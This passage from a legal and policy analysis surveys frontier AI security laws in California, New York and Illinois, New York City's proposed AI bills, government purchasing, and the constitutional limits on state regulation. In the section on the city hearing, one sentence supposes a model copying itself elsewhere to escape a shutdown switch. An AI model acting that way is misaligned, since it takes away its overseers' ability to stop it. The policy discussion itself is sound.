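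The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly gave the emergency agency and the attorney general access to the report on request, but the copy they receive may also be redacted. The auditor may therefore know much more about a developer's security than the officials who enforce the law.

California is deciding who is qualified to do outside reviews before requiring any company to hire a reviewer. SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, directs the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations by January 1, 2028. The criteria must take account of technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies under review. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers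 from competing AI companies. The verifiers would have expertise in assessing an AI system's risks, a broader task than the Illinois auditor's compliance check.

But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. The practical incentive to get an audit is its use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under one of the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A company with a favorable audit might find this valuable, while a company that expects a poor result can avoid being audited.

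California's lawmakers seem to have considered something more ambitious. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) listed the bill's subject as a "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission", but the final law contains no such commission. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, nonetheless said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", which describes what SB 813 might become more accurately than what it now requires.

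Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day, creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. An early version set minimum standards for audits carried out under any state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Since SB 53 does not require an audit, the registry is unlikely to change much for frontier developers in the near term. It could make a later audit requirement easier to pass, because critics could no longer object that the state cannot identify competent auditors.

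Illinois might benefit sooner from California's designation of auditors. Its law requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but creates no list of qualified firms, so a developer could cite a California designation as evidence. But California has until January 1, 2028, to write its criteria, and Illinois's audit requirement starts the same day, so Illinois developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

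### How the laws defer to federal rules

All three states allow a federal rule to take the place of some state requirements. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must set incident reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text, and as long as it does, the state treats it as complying with SB 53's section on incident reporting.

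The arrangement can give voluntary federal guidance legal force. Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, published voluntary guidance with a 72-hour deadline for reporting the incidents that SB 53 covers. If California designated the guidance, a developer that opted in and missed the deadline would violate state law, even though the federal government could not enforce the deadline itself. California would presumably reject guidance with a 30-day deadline as too weak.

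The federal text does not have to require a report to California, so a developer could report an incident only to federal authorities, and state officials might learn of it late or not at all. New York's version is much the same, except that the developer must send the state a copy of any report it makes to federal authorities. This adds almost no burden for the developer and seems clearly preferable, since a state's emergency officials may have to respond to the incident.

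California and New York allow developers to follow a federal standard in place of the state rules on incident reports, but not in place of the requirement to publish a security plan. If a federal agency wrote a detailed standard for guarding model weights, a developer could adopt it as the content of its plan, but would still have to publish the plan under state law unless Congress removed that duty.

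Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole act, including the duties to write a plan and undergo an audit, by following a designated federal text, but it sets stricter conditions. The federal text must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, as well as comparable incident reporting and mitigation of catastrophic risk. The law directs the emergency agency to designate one or more such texts, but this may be impossible for now. Congress has not enacted an audit requirement for frontier developers, and the White House accord of September 2026 commits only the companies that chose to sign it.

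SB 53 defers to the federal government in two other ways. It does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a defense contract that forbade disclosure of a model could override a duty to publish information about it. California's Department of Technology, which recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, must also align those updates with any federal definition consistent with the act's purposes. The New York and Illinois laws have no similar provisions, but all three laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

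These provisions weaken the complaint that state laws inevitably make companies report the same incident under conflicting rules. A single federal reporting standard could satisfy all three state laws if it were strict enough and the state agencies accepted it. For Illinois, it would also have to come with audits and the other safeguards.

### Enforcement and the next legislative sessions

As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. The duties in New York and Illinois start on January 1, 2027, and Illinois developers have another year before they need a plan. Any record of enforcement so far would therefore come from California, and the public can see only part of it. The attorney general must sue to obtain a civil penalty, and the lawsuit would ordinarily be public, but incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law.

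Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information on incidents. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. The early reports will be hard to interpret. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt, so a report could list no incidents even if model weights had been stolen several times.

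The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue that qualifies a company as a large frontier developer, and far less than the cost RAND reported for training GPT-4. The total could be larger if a court counted each day or each model as a separate violation, but the laws do not specify how to count violations when a developer departs from its plan for months. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law in all three states without owing this civil penalty.

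From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the cost of administering the law. This resembles a license, but the statement mainly identifies the company's offices, owners and contacts, and officials cannot refuse one because they consider the company's security poor. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share. The payments may be more useful than the statements, because they spare both states from funding their oversight of these companies out of general taxes.

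New York is the most likely of the three states to add requirements without passing another statute. Its new office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including making developers send it their security plans. Because this power concerns information, it would probably not allow the office to require every developer to meet a particular security level. In California, the legislature would have to make any further changes. It is due to receive the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions by January 1, 2027.

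A federal objection can stop a state bill even without legal force, as happened in Utah. Representative Fiefia's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans, combining security and consumer protection in one bill. In a February 2026 letter, the White House called the bill "unfixable", which ruled out the usual compromise of narrowing it until its opponents could tolerate it.

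The letter could not preempt state laws, and New York and Illinois completed theirs in the following months. Its influence was presumably political. Republicans control Utah's legislature and had reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president, whereas Democrats govern the three states that have enacted frontier laws. HB 286's failure is therefore weak evidence about its merits. The bill would have imposed weaker security requirements on developers than the Illinois law does. Fiefia has promised to reintroduce it, so Utah's legislature may face the same choice in its 2027 session.

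## What can cities and counties do?

Cities and counties can do little to make a frontier developer more secure but can do a good deal to limit the damage when someone uses a model to attack them. Any legal power they have comes from their state.

### Home rule and how a state withdraws it

Under home rule, a state constitution or statute lets cities legislate on local matters without asking the legislature for permission each time. California's constitution, for example, allows cities and counties to adopt public health and safety ordinances that do not conflict with the state's general laws, and New York's grants similar power. In some states, such as Virginia, local governments have only the powers that the legislature expressly grants or that those grants clearly imply. A Virginia county that wanted to license AI auditors would have to find a statute that allowed it or ask the legislature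 to pass one.

Home rule does not stop a state legislature from taking over a subject. California's *Business and Professions Code section 11280*, as published by Public.Law, reserves the regulation of time-share plans to the state but leaves local zoning and building codes alone. State law can also displace a local rule by implication. According to guidance on mobile-home parks from the California Department of Housing and Community Development (2022), this can happen even where state law covers a subject only in part, if the ordinance harms the state's residents more than it might benefit the locality. That test could count against a city rule on AI models, because a developer might have to change its product for everyone to satisfy one city.

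SB 53 expressly bars only local rules "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and their management of catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore could not order either company to keep model weights off employees' laptops. It could still apply its fire code to their offices, because that code covers every business. It could probably also set rules for a clinic that uses a chatbot, since a clinic is not a frontier developer. A local rule about harms too small to count as catastrophic might be allowed, though a developer would argue that the same safeguards prevent both kinds of harm.

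The act does not guarantee local officials much information in return. A developer could send its 24-hour report of an imminent danger to a city's police department, but it may choose a different authority. The act also lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but that provision does not mention cities or counties.

### New York City's bills

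New York City has nonetheless tried to regulate AI models directly. Council Speaker Julie Menin unveiled a package of bills on September 25, 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). Menin said the legislation would be the first in the nation (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). No other city council appears to have taken up comparable rules for frontier models.

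The main bill would prohibit companies from marketing, selling or deploying certain AI models in the city unless a human operator could shut them down and a third party had validated them for safety, performance, privacy and disparate impact. A violation could cost up to $25,000, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Other bills would protect whistleblowers and let people sue over foreseeable misuse if a company had failed to take reasonable precautions. Members of the public could also file complaints with the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and receive 25 percent of any money the city recovered. The council says the package applies to companies that have a location in the city and serve its residents, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *紐約市議會推AI監管*.

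For the first time since 2022, all 51 council members sat as a single committee for the hearing on October 5. Menin had invited the chief executives of five companies, but none came. Four companies sent other witnesses: Logan Graham of Anthropic, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. Three former employees of AI companies also testified: Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic; Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI; and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. When Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, Dwyer said she did not know, but that even 1 percent would be unacceptable.

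The companies disagreed about the city's role. Graham told the council that state and local governments have a part in developing rules, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Friend called for a comprehensive federal framework and cited national security, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026). Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta supported outside evaluators. But a company can favor outside evaluation and still oppose a city law that makes such evaluation a condition of doing business.

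Coxon, who supported stronger oversight, told the council that shutdown switches "may be helpful in the short term" but were unlikely to be enough. A switch works only on copies the operator controls, so it would not stop a stolen copy of the weights or a copy the model had made of itself elsewhere. It is also unclear who would use the switch. Dugan calls it "city-run", while other accounts describe a capability the product must have. Either version would require little of a developer that can already turn off its own service.

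SpaceX's AI unit did not attend the hearing despite a subpoena, the first Menin had issued as speaker, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026). It testified later in October, after the council threatened to go to court, and Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The bills were still under consideration in early October. The council has shown that it can make companies answer questions in public, which has some value, but it has not yet shown that it can make them do anything else.

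Menin has pointed out that the city already regulates businesses from barber shops to nail salons. Unlike AI developers, however, those businesses serve a single neighborhood and are not subject to a special state law on catastrophic risks. Developers would probably argue that this law, New York's RAISE Act, leaves no room for a city to regulate the same subject. Menin has accepted such limits on another issue. Asked on December 3 whether the city should require licenses or plates for e-bikes, she said that this "has to be done at the state level", according to CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills* (2026).

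The council is better placed to handle ordinary consumer protection. In November it voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same goods, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. City investigators can check compliance by comparing what two shoppers pay.

### Buying conditions

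A city can decide which AI products to buy without having authority over how models are trained. Its contracts can require a supplier to keep the city's data separate, limit what an AI agent may do on city computers, and show the city the results of an outside security review. A city can also decline to use a product. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has banned AI in New York's elementary and middle schools, according to TechRadar's *Nothing has to be*.

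A requirement to report theft might be the most valuable contract term, because it could fill the gap left by the state frontier laws. A contract could require the developer to notify the city within 72 hours of any theft of the model the city uses, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The developer would reasonably want these notices kept confidential, since a notice sent to dozens of city halls would soon leak.

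But a developer can refuse a city's terms. A city that spends $2 million a year on an AI assistant provides at most 0.4 percent of the revenue of any company that state law classifies as a large frontier developer. Many cities also buy AI as a feature of another company's software and never negotiate with the developer. A buyer that insists on terms nobody else requests may end up with a worse product.

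States have more bargaining power, and some already use it. Texas agencies generally may not sign or renew a contract for a cloud service unless the service is certified under the Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program. The stricter of the program's two levels is for systems that handle confidential data. Texas also accepts verification by GovRAMP, a nonprofit that checks suppliers to state and local governments against NIST's security controls. A supplier can therefore avoid a separate review for each customer, and a small city can ask for the certification without employing anyone who could do the review.

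These certifications were designed to protect the government's data. They may also protect the weights of a model that runs inside the certified service, since the same access controls apply to both, but they do not cover the separate network where the developer trains its next model. A state could ask for security there too, but a contract looks more like regulation the further it reaches beyond the product being sold. In California, a city that imposed such terms only on frontier developers would risk conflict with SB 53, while a general rule for all software suppliers would probably be safe.

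### The city's own systems and services

Local governments can protect their own computers by patching known flaws, requiring multifactor authentication and keeping backups that an attacker cannot reach. These measures work against an attacker who uses a stolen model, a lawful subscription or a model whose weights anyone can download, although they do not secure the models themselves. No rule on American developers could cover all three cases.

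Much the same is true of water systems, public hospitals and emergency services. A water utility can make sure its staff can run the pumps by hand, and a hospital can practice admitting patients with its network down. A city health department can look for unusual clusters of illness. None of these measures would stop a customer from using a model to help with a pathogen, though detecting an outbreak early might give doctors a few more days to respond.

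Many local governments struggle with the cyberattacks they already face. In July 2025, St. Paul, Minnesota, a city of about 300,000 people, shut down much of its network because of a cyberattack, and the governor sent in the National Guard's cyber specialists. Smaller cities and counties have even fewer resources.

Federal support shrank in the same year. In March 2025, the federal government cut about $10 million a year from the nonprofit that runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local governments about attacks. The remaining federal funding ended on September 30, and the center began to rely on membership fees. The main federal grant program for state and local cybersecurity, for which Congress had provided $1 billion over four years, lapsed on the same day. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026, which makes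 it hard for a county to rely on the program to hire a security engineer.

New York has far more resources than most cities, but it has had trouble keeping track of its own AI. In 2024, Council Member Julie Menin cited a state audit that found incomplete AI governance in key agencies, and she described a tool that the education department had not reported (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926*, 2024). A 2022 local law requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year, but Government Technology reported that compliance had been inconsistent. In November 2025, the council voted to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted this as at least the city's third attempt in six years to build a regulatory framework.

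That office would set standards for how agencies develop, buy and deploy AI, according to the New York City Council, so it could be well suited to writing security terms for contracts. It would be much less suited to judging whether an outside validator had tested a frontier model properly.

### Data-center permits

Cities and counties have land-use power over the buildings where developers train and run models. A county that approves a data center can usually set conditions on fences, distance from the road, backup power and access for fire crews. Physical security matters for model weights, which is why the SL5 draft standard relies on single-building enclaves.

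A permit is still a poor way to secure a model. The building may serve many customers, the models inside it change every few months, and a developer can copy the weights to a data center in another state. Local planners would not normally know which models a building held, and publishing that information would help thieves. A county that asks for too much may also lose the project and its tax revenue to a neighbor. A government can refuse data centers altogether, and New York's governor has placed a moratorium on building them in the state, according to Dugan. But refusing them gives a government no say over the security of data centers built elsewhere.

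Disputes over data centers have been about their effects on neighbors. The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that help power its data center across the state line in Memphis. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, the Justice Department tried to end the suit partly on national security grounds, noting that the Pentagon relies on AI tools, and a federal judge refused in October. The suit concerns federal air permits, not local zoning or the protection of model weights. But since the department invoked national security against a pollution claim, a county that put conditions about model weights in a building permit should expect at least as much resistance.

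### Is a city standard worth having?

Local governments have a good claim to a say in AI security because their services would have to deal with the effects of attacks. If someone used a model to disable a hospital's computers, city ambulances would have to take patients elsewhere, whatever federal officials had decided about the developer's safeguards. Menin also hopes that a city law would prompt Congress and other governments to act, which may be the most realistic benefit of her package.

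However, a city that bears the harm does not necessarily have the means to prevent it. A $25,000 penalty is one-fortieth of California's maximum, and a city agency would need the same engineers that states have trouble hiring. New York may have enough influence to try. Dugan notes that it has about 394,000 technology jobs and major offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Almost no other city could expect a developer to change its security practices to keep doing business there, and a developer that did so might then face a different demand from the next city.

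A shared purchasing standard avoids much of this difficulty. If states wrote the terms and let cities use the same contracts, as they already do for many other products, a developer that refused the terms would lose many customers at once. One team of experts could review the evidence for all the governments involved. The standard would not cover models that governments do not buy, so cities would also need to spend money on backups, manual controls and trained staff.

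## What do the Constitution and federal law allow states to do now?

A state may set security standards for AI developers unless the Constitution or a valid federal law forbids it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly displaces the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and no court appears to have blocked any of them. The main limits on the states come from constitutional doctrines that courts developed in cases on other subjects, including cantaloupes, pork, Holocaust-era insurance and lawyers' advertising, and judges have barely begun to apply these doctrines to AI.

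Congress has come close to displacing these laws. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language that November. Their leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it in December 2025. Congress usually passes a defense bill each December, so supporters of a moratorium may try again in 2026, before the new Congress takes office.

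### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties but does not mention presidential orders. An agency can displace state law by regulation, but only with power that Congress gave it.

The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, whom it had sentenced to death, because he had raised the issue too late. Although the country had a treaty obligation at stake, the Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president power to override the state's rules.

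Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, does not claim that power. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declares a policy of "minimally burdensome" national regulation and directs agencies to use their existing powers against state laws that conflict with that policy.

### The task force, the list and the broadband money

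The order first told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and Pam Bondi did so on January 9, 2026. In her memo, she said the task force would argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. A state can keep enforcing a law until a court blocks it, according to Farmer (2026) in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*.

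The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. Frontier laws could fit only the second description. The order named only Colorado's law, but Mondaq's *March 2026* included SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the other laws that might be affected. Commerce seems to have missed its March 11 deadline, since in late April Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described the list as something that had been due.

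The delay matters because the order threatens the funding only of states whose laws are on the list. Those states would lose their shares of about $21 billion from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, or BEAD, which pays for internet networks in places that lack them. The threat covers only "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has paid for construction, and applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

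That last phrase probably limits the threat considerably. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but it required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. The drinking age has an obvious connection to highway safety. A duty to report stolen model weights has little to do with laying cable in rural Illinois. To supply a connection, the order tells Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten the networks and the applications that need them. But Congress created BEAD in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, and a court may doubt that Commerce can add this condition on its own.

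A state might give in before any court rules. The order also directed agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. California could accept such a grant and keep SB 53 on the books, but it would not enforce the law for several years.

### The FCC and the FTC

The order's most direct threat to frontier laws is its instruction to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC was to begin within 90 days of the Commerce list. Such a standard could displace the frontier laws' requirements for incident reports and published safety plans.

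However, the FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, which do not include training a model. The agency lost on a similar point in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). In 2018 it had repealed its rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally and tried to stop states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt to stop the states, reasoning that an agency cannot preempt state law in an area it has no authority to regulate.

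On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that, under the FTC's theory, a company may deceive its customers if it intentionally steers a model's answers away from what customers reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The state law would then conflict with the federal ban. In its announcement, the FTC gave Colorado's 2024 act as an example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

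The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the commission it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. EFF also argued that the statement would itself violate the First Amendment by making a federal agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) supports the first objection. Diana Levine lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury found the manufacturer's warning inadequate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared that its approval of a drug's label preempted suits like hers. The Court refused to defer to that declaration, partly because Congress had not authorized the FDA to preempt state law directly. The FTC did invite public comment, which the FDA had failed to do, but inviting comment does not give an agency authority that Congress has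 not granted.

The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even a final version that courts accepted would have little effect on a security standard, because securing a model's weights does not change its output. It might affect a rule requiring models to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, but a developer that tells customers about its models' refusals is hardly deceiving them.

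### The suits over Colorado's law

The administration has also gone to court against Colorado's law. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the 2024 act before it took effect. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was forcing it to redesign Grok to fit the state's views on fairness, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also argued that the act reached far outside Colorado because it applied to any system that affected even one resident.

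The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later on different grounds, claiming that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act made companies guard against unintended discrimination but exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*.

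No judge has ruled on these arguments. On April 27, the court approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general. xAI would wait to seek an injunction until the state had finished writing rules for the act or any replacement, and the attorney general would not enforce the act until 14 days after a decision on the injunction, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. Violations before that date are also exempt from penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced the act with its milder law on notices and appeals. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new rules for October 26, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026), so the case may well continue past January 1, 2027, when the new law takes effect.

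The lawsuit probably added to existing pressure on Colorado to scale back its act. Legislators had already delayed the act once, and a working group that the governor convened in 2025 had recommended many of the changes.

Most of these arguments would not work against a frontier law. SB 53 has no diversity exemption and does not regulate how Grok answers questions. Akerman, a law firm, draws the same contrast between Colorado's original act and the Illinois frontier law. It compares the Illinois law to securities laws that require companies to disclose risks and let the public judge them.

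No one appears to have sued over a frontier AI law. The duties in New York and Illinois have not begun, and companies that already publish safety plans have little reason to challenge SB 53. A developer that sued now might also struggle to get emergency relief. In July 2026, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake intimate images, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not assess its free-speech claim. xAI has appealed. A company that has followed SB 53 since January would have to explain a longer delay.

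### Burdens on interstate commerce

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it unduly. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and outside businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would carry its name. Bruce Church grew high-quality melons in Arizona but packed them 31 miles away in California, and it would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant in Arizona to comply. The Supreme Court ruled for the company because promoting Arizona's reputation for melons did not justify requiring a new plant.

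The Court made such challenges harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. Californians import nearly all their pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not control how people in other states do business. All nine justices rejected a general rule against laws with that effect. The producers also lost under *Pike*, though the majority could not agree on why. Some thought judges had no way to weigh money against animal welfare, while others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden on commerce.

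The pork case helps states defend a security standard, since protecting people from a mass attack is at least as important as preventing cruelty to pigs. A standard that covers every frontier developer also does not favor local companies, and in California it imposes costs on some of the state's most valuable businesses as well as on companies elsewhere. Publishing a plan costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

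A developer would have a better argument against a demanding technical rule. A pork producer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer cannot protect a model by securing only the copy that Californians use, because a thief could steal a less secure copy. Any state's rule on securing model weights therefore becomes a rule for the whole company. If Illinois required something like RAND's fifth security level, a developer might have to stop training one model across data centers in several states. It could also argue that most of the benefit would go to people outside Illinois, while courts applying *Pike* consider local benefits.

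This argument might defeat a rule at the highest level, but it is weak against rules that require basic protections. Multifactor authentication and access logs burden interstate commerce very little, and they benefit Illinois residents even if they also benefit people in other states.

The pork decision also left room to challenge laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. Suppose a Texas company trains a model in Texas, uses it only internally and does no business in Illinois. An Illinois rule for that model would be in serious doubt, however dangerous theft of the model might be. A legislature can reduce the risk of a successful challenge by applying its rule only to companies that develop, sell or operate models in the state.

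### Foreign affairs

States may not conduct their own foreign policy. In the leading case, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that generally barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, whose military government was notorious for its abuses. Three months after Massachusetts passed the law in 1996, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. The Court reasoned that a state penalty the president could not lift weakened his bargaining position.

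*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) involved a California law that required insurers to publicly disclose information about policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs collect unpaid claims. President Clinton had made an agreement with Germany that relied on a voluntary settlement process. The Court held, 5 to 4, that California's law interfered with the president's policy, even though the agreement did not expressly preempt state law.

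An opponent of state security standards could build on *Garamendi*. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely to steal frontier models, and a state might expose a theft while federal officials were negotiating with the government responsible. If the president signed an agreement with China on handling AI incidents, a state rule requiring public disclosure of those incidents would look much like California's insurance law.

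However, current frontier laws don't single out any country, and they keep incident reports confidential. Requiring companies to secure their systems does not become foreign policy just because some attackers work for foreign governments. The Court also said in *Medellín* that its decisions on settling claims with other countries cover a narrow set of circumstances. A White House preference for light regulation, or a voluntary accord with American companies, falls far short of an agreement with another country.

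State rules that name a foreign country would be the ones vulnerable to legal challenge. A state that barred developers from selling model access to Chinese companies would be imposing its own sanctions, and *Crosby* suggests that putting the ban in the state's purchasing contracts would not avoid the problem.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The limit on compelled speech is the greatest danger to the frontier laws as written, because they mostly require companies to publish and report information.

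States rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts apply much stricter tests to most other compelled speech.

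A pending case may decide how far this rule extends to AI. California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to block it. In March 2026, a federal judge refused, finding that the summaries help the public decide whether to use a model, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. But he also cautioned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on November 18. It had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

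xAI wants the court to confine *Zauderer* to advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. If it succeeds, many transparency rules for AI would be in doubt, as LawAI warned. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, defends the law. It argued in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that AI companies control information that the public needs and that disclosure laws can break their hold on it.

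Courts might treat facts in a security plan, such as whether a company keeps its weights on isolated servers, differently from predictions on publicly disputed subjects, such as whether its next model might contribute to the deaths of 50 people. The Ninth Circuit has been hostile to laws that compel companies to state opinions. In 2024, it held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech. A month earlier, it had held much the same about a law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. Businesses had to give those assessments to the attorney general on request but did not have to publish them, so a reporting requirement may be struck down even if the reports stay confidential.

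California could respond that SB 53 lets a developer conclude that its model poses almost no risk. It could also argue that a judgment about offensive speech differs from one about cyberattacks or stolen weights. I think the state has the better argument on weights and incident reports, but the required assessments of catastrophic risk are harder to defend.

xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation. The judge found the claim too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. Frontier developers would have an even weaker version of it, because the frontier laws let them redact trade secrets.

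A state could avoid most of the speech problem by regulating conduct directly. For example, a rule requiring two employees to approve any copy of the weights would not compel anyone to speak. But direct rules cost developers more than disclosure does, which makes a challenge under *Pike* more plausible. A ban on releasing a model would also raise the speech problem again, especially for a developer that wants to publish its weights, because courts have treated computer code as speech in some circumstances.

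### Export controls and government secrets

A state rule is invalid if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, but not merely because it is stricter. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), federal rules judged the ripeness of Florida avocados by picking date and size, while California barred any avocado with less than 8 percent oil. The Supreme Court found no direct conflict, because growers could satisfy both rules by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. Similarly, a developer that met a federal standard for protecting model weights could usually add an extra safeguard required by Illinois.

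State audit requirements could conflict with federal export rules. Federal law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export that needs a license. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. A state could not make a developer show controlled technology to an auditor's foreign employees without a required license. The developer could normally avoid the conflict by insisting on an auditor with eligible staff.

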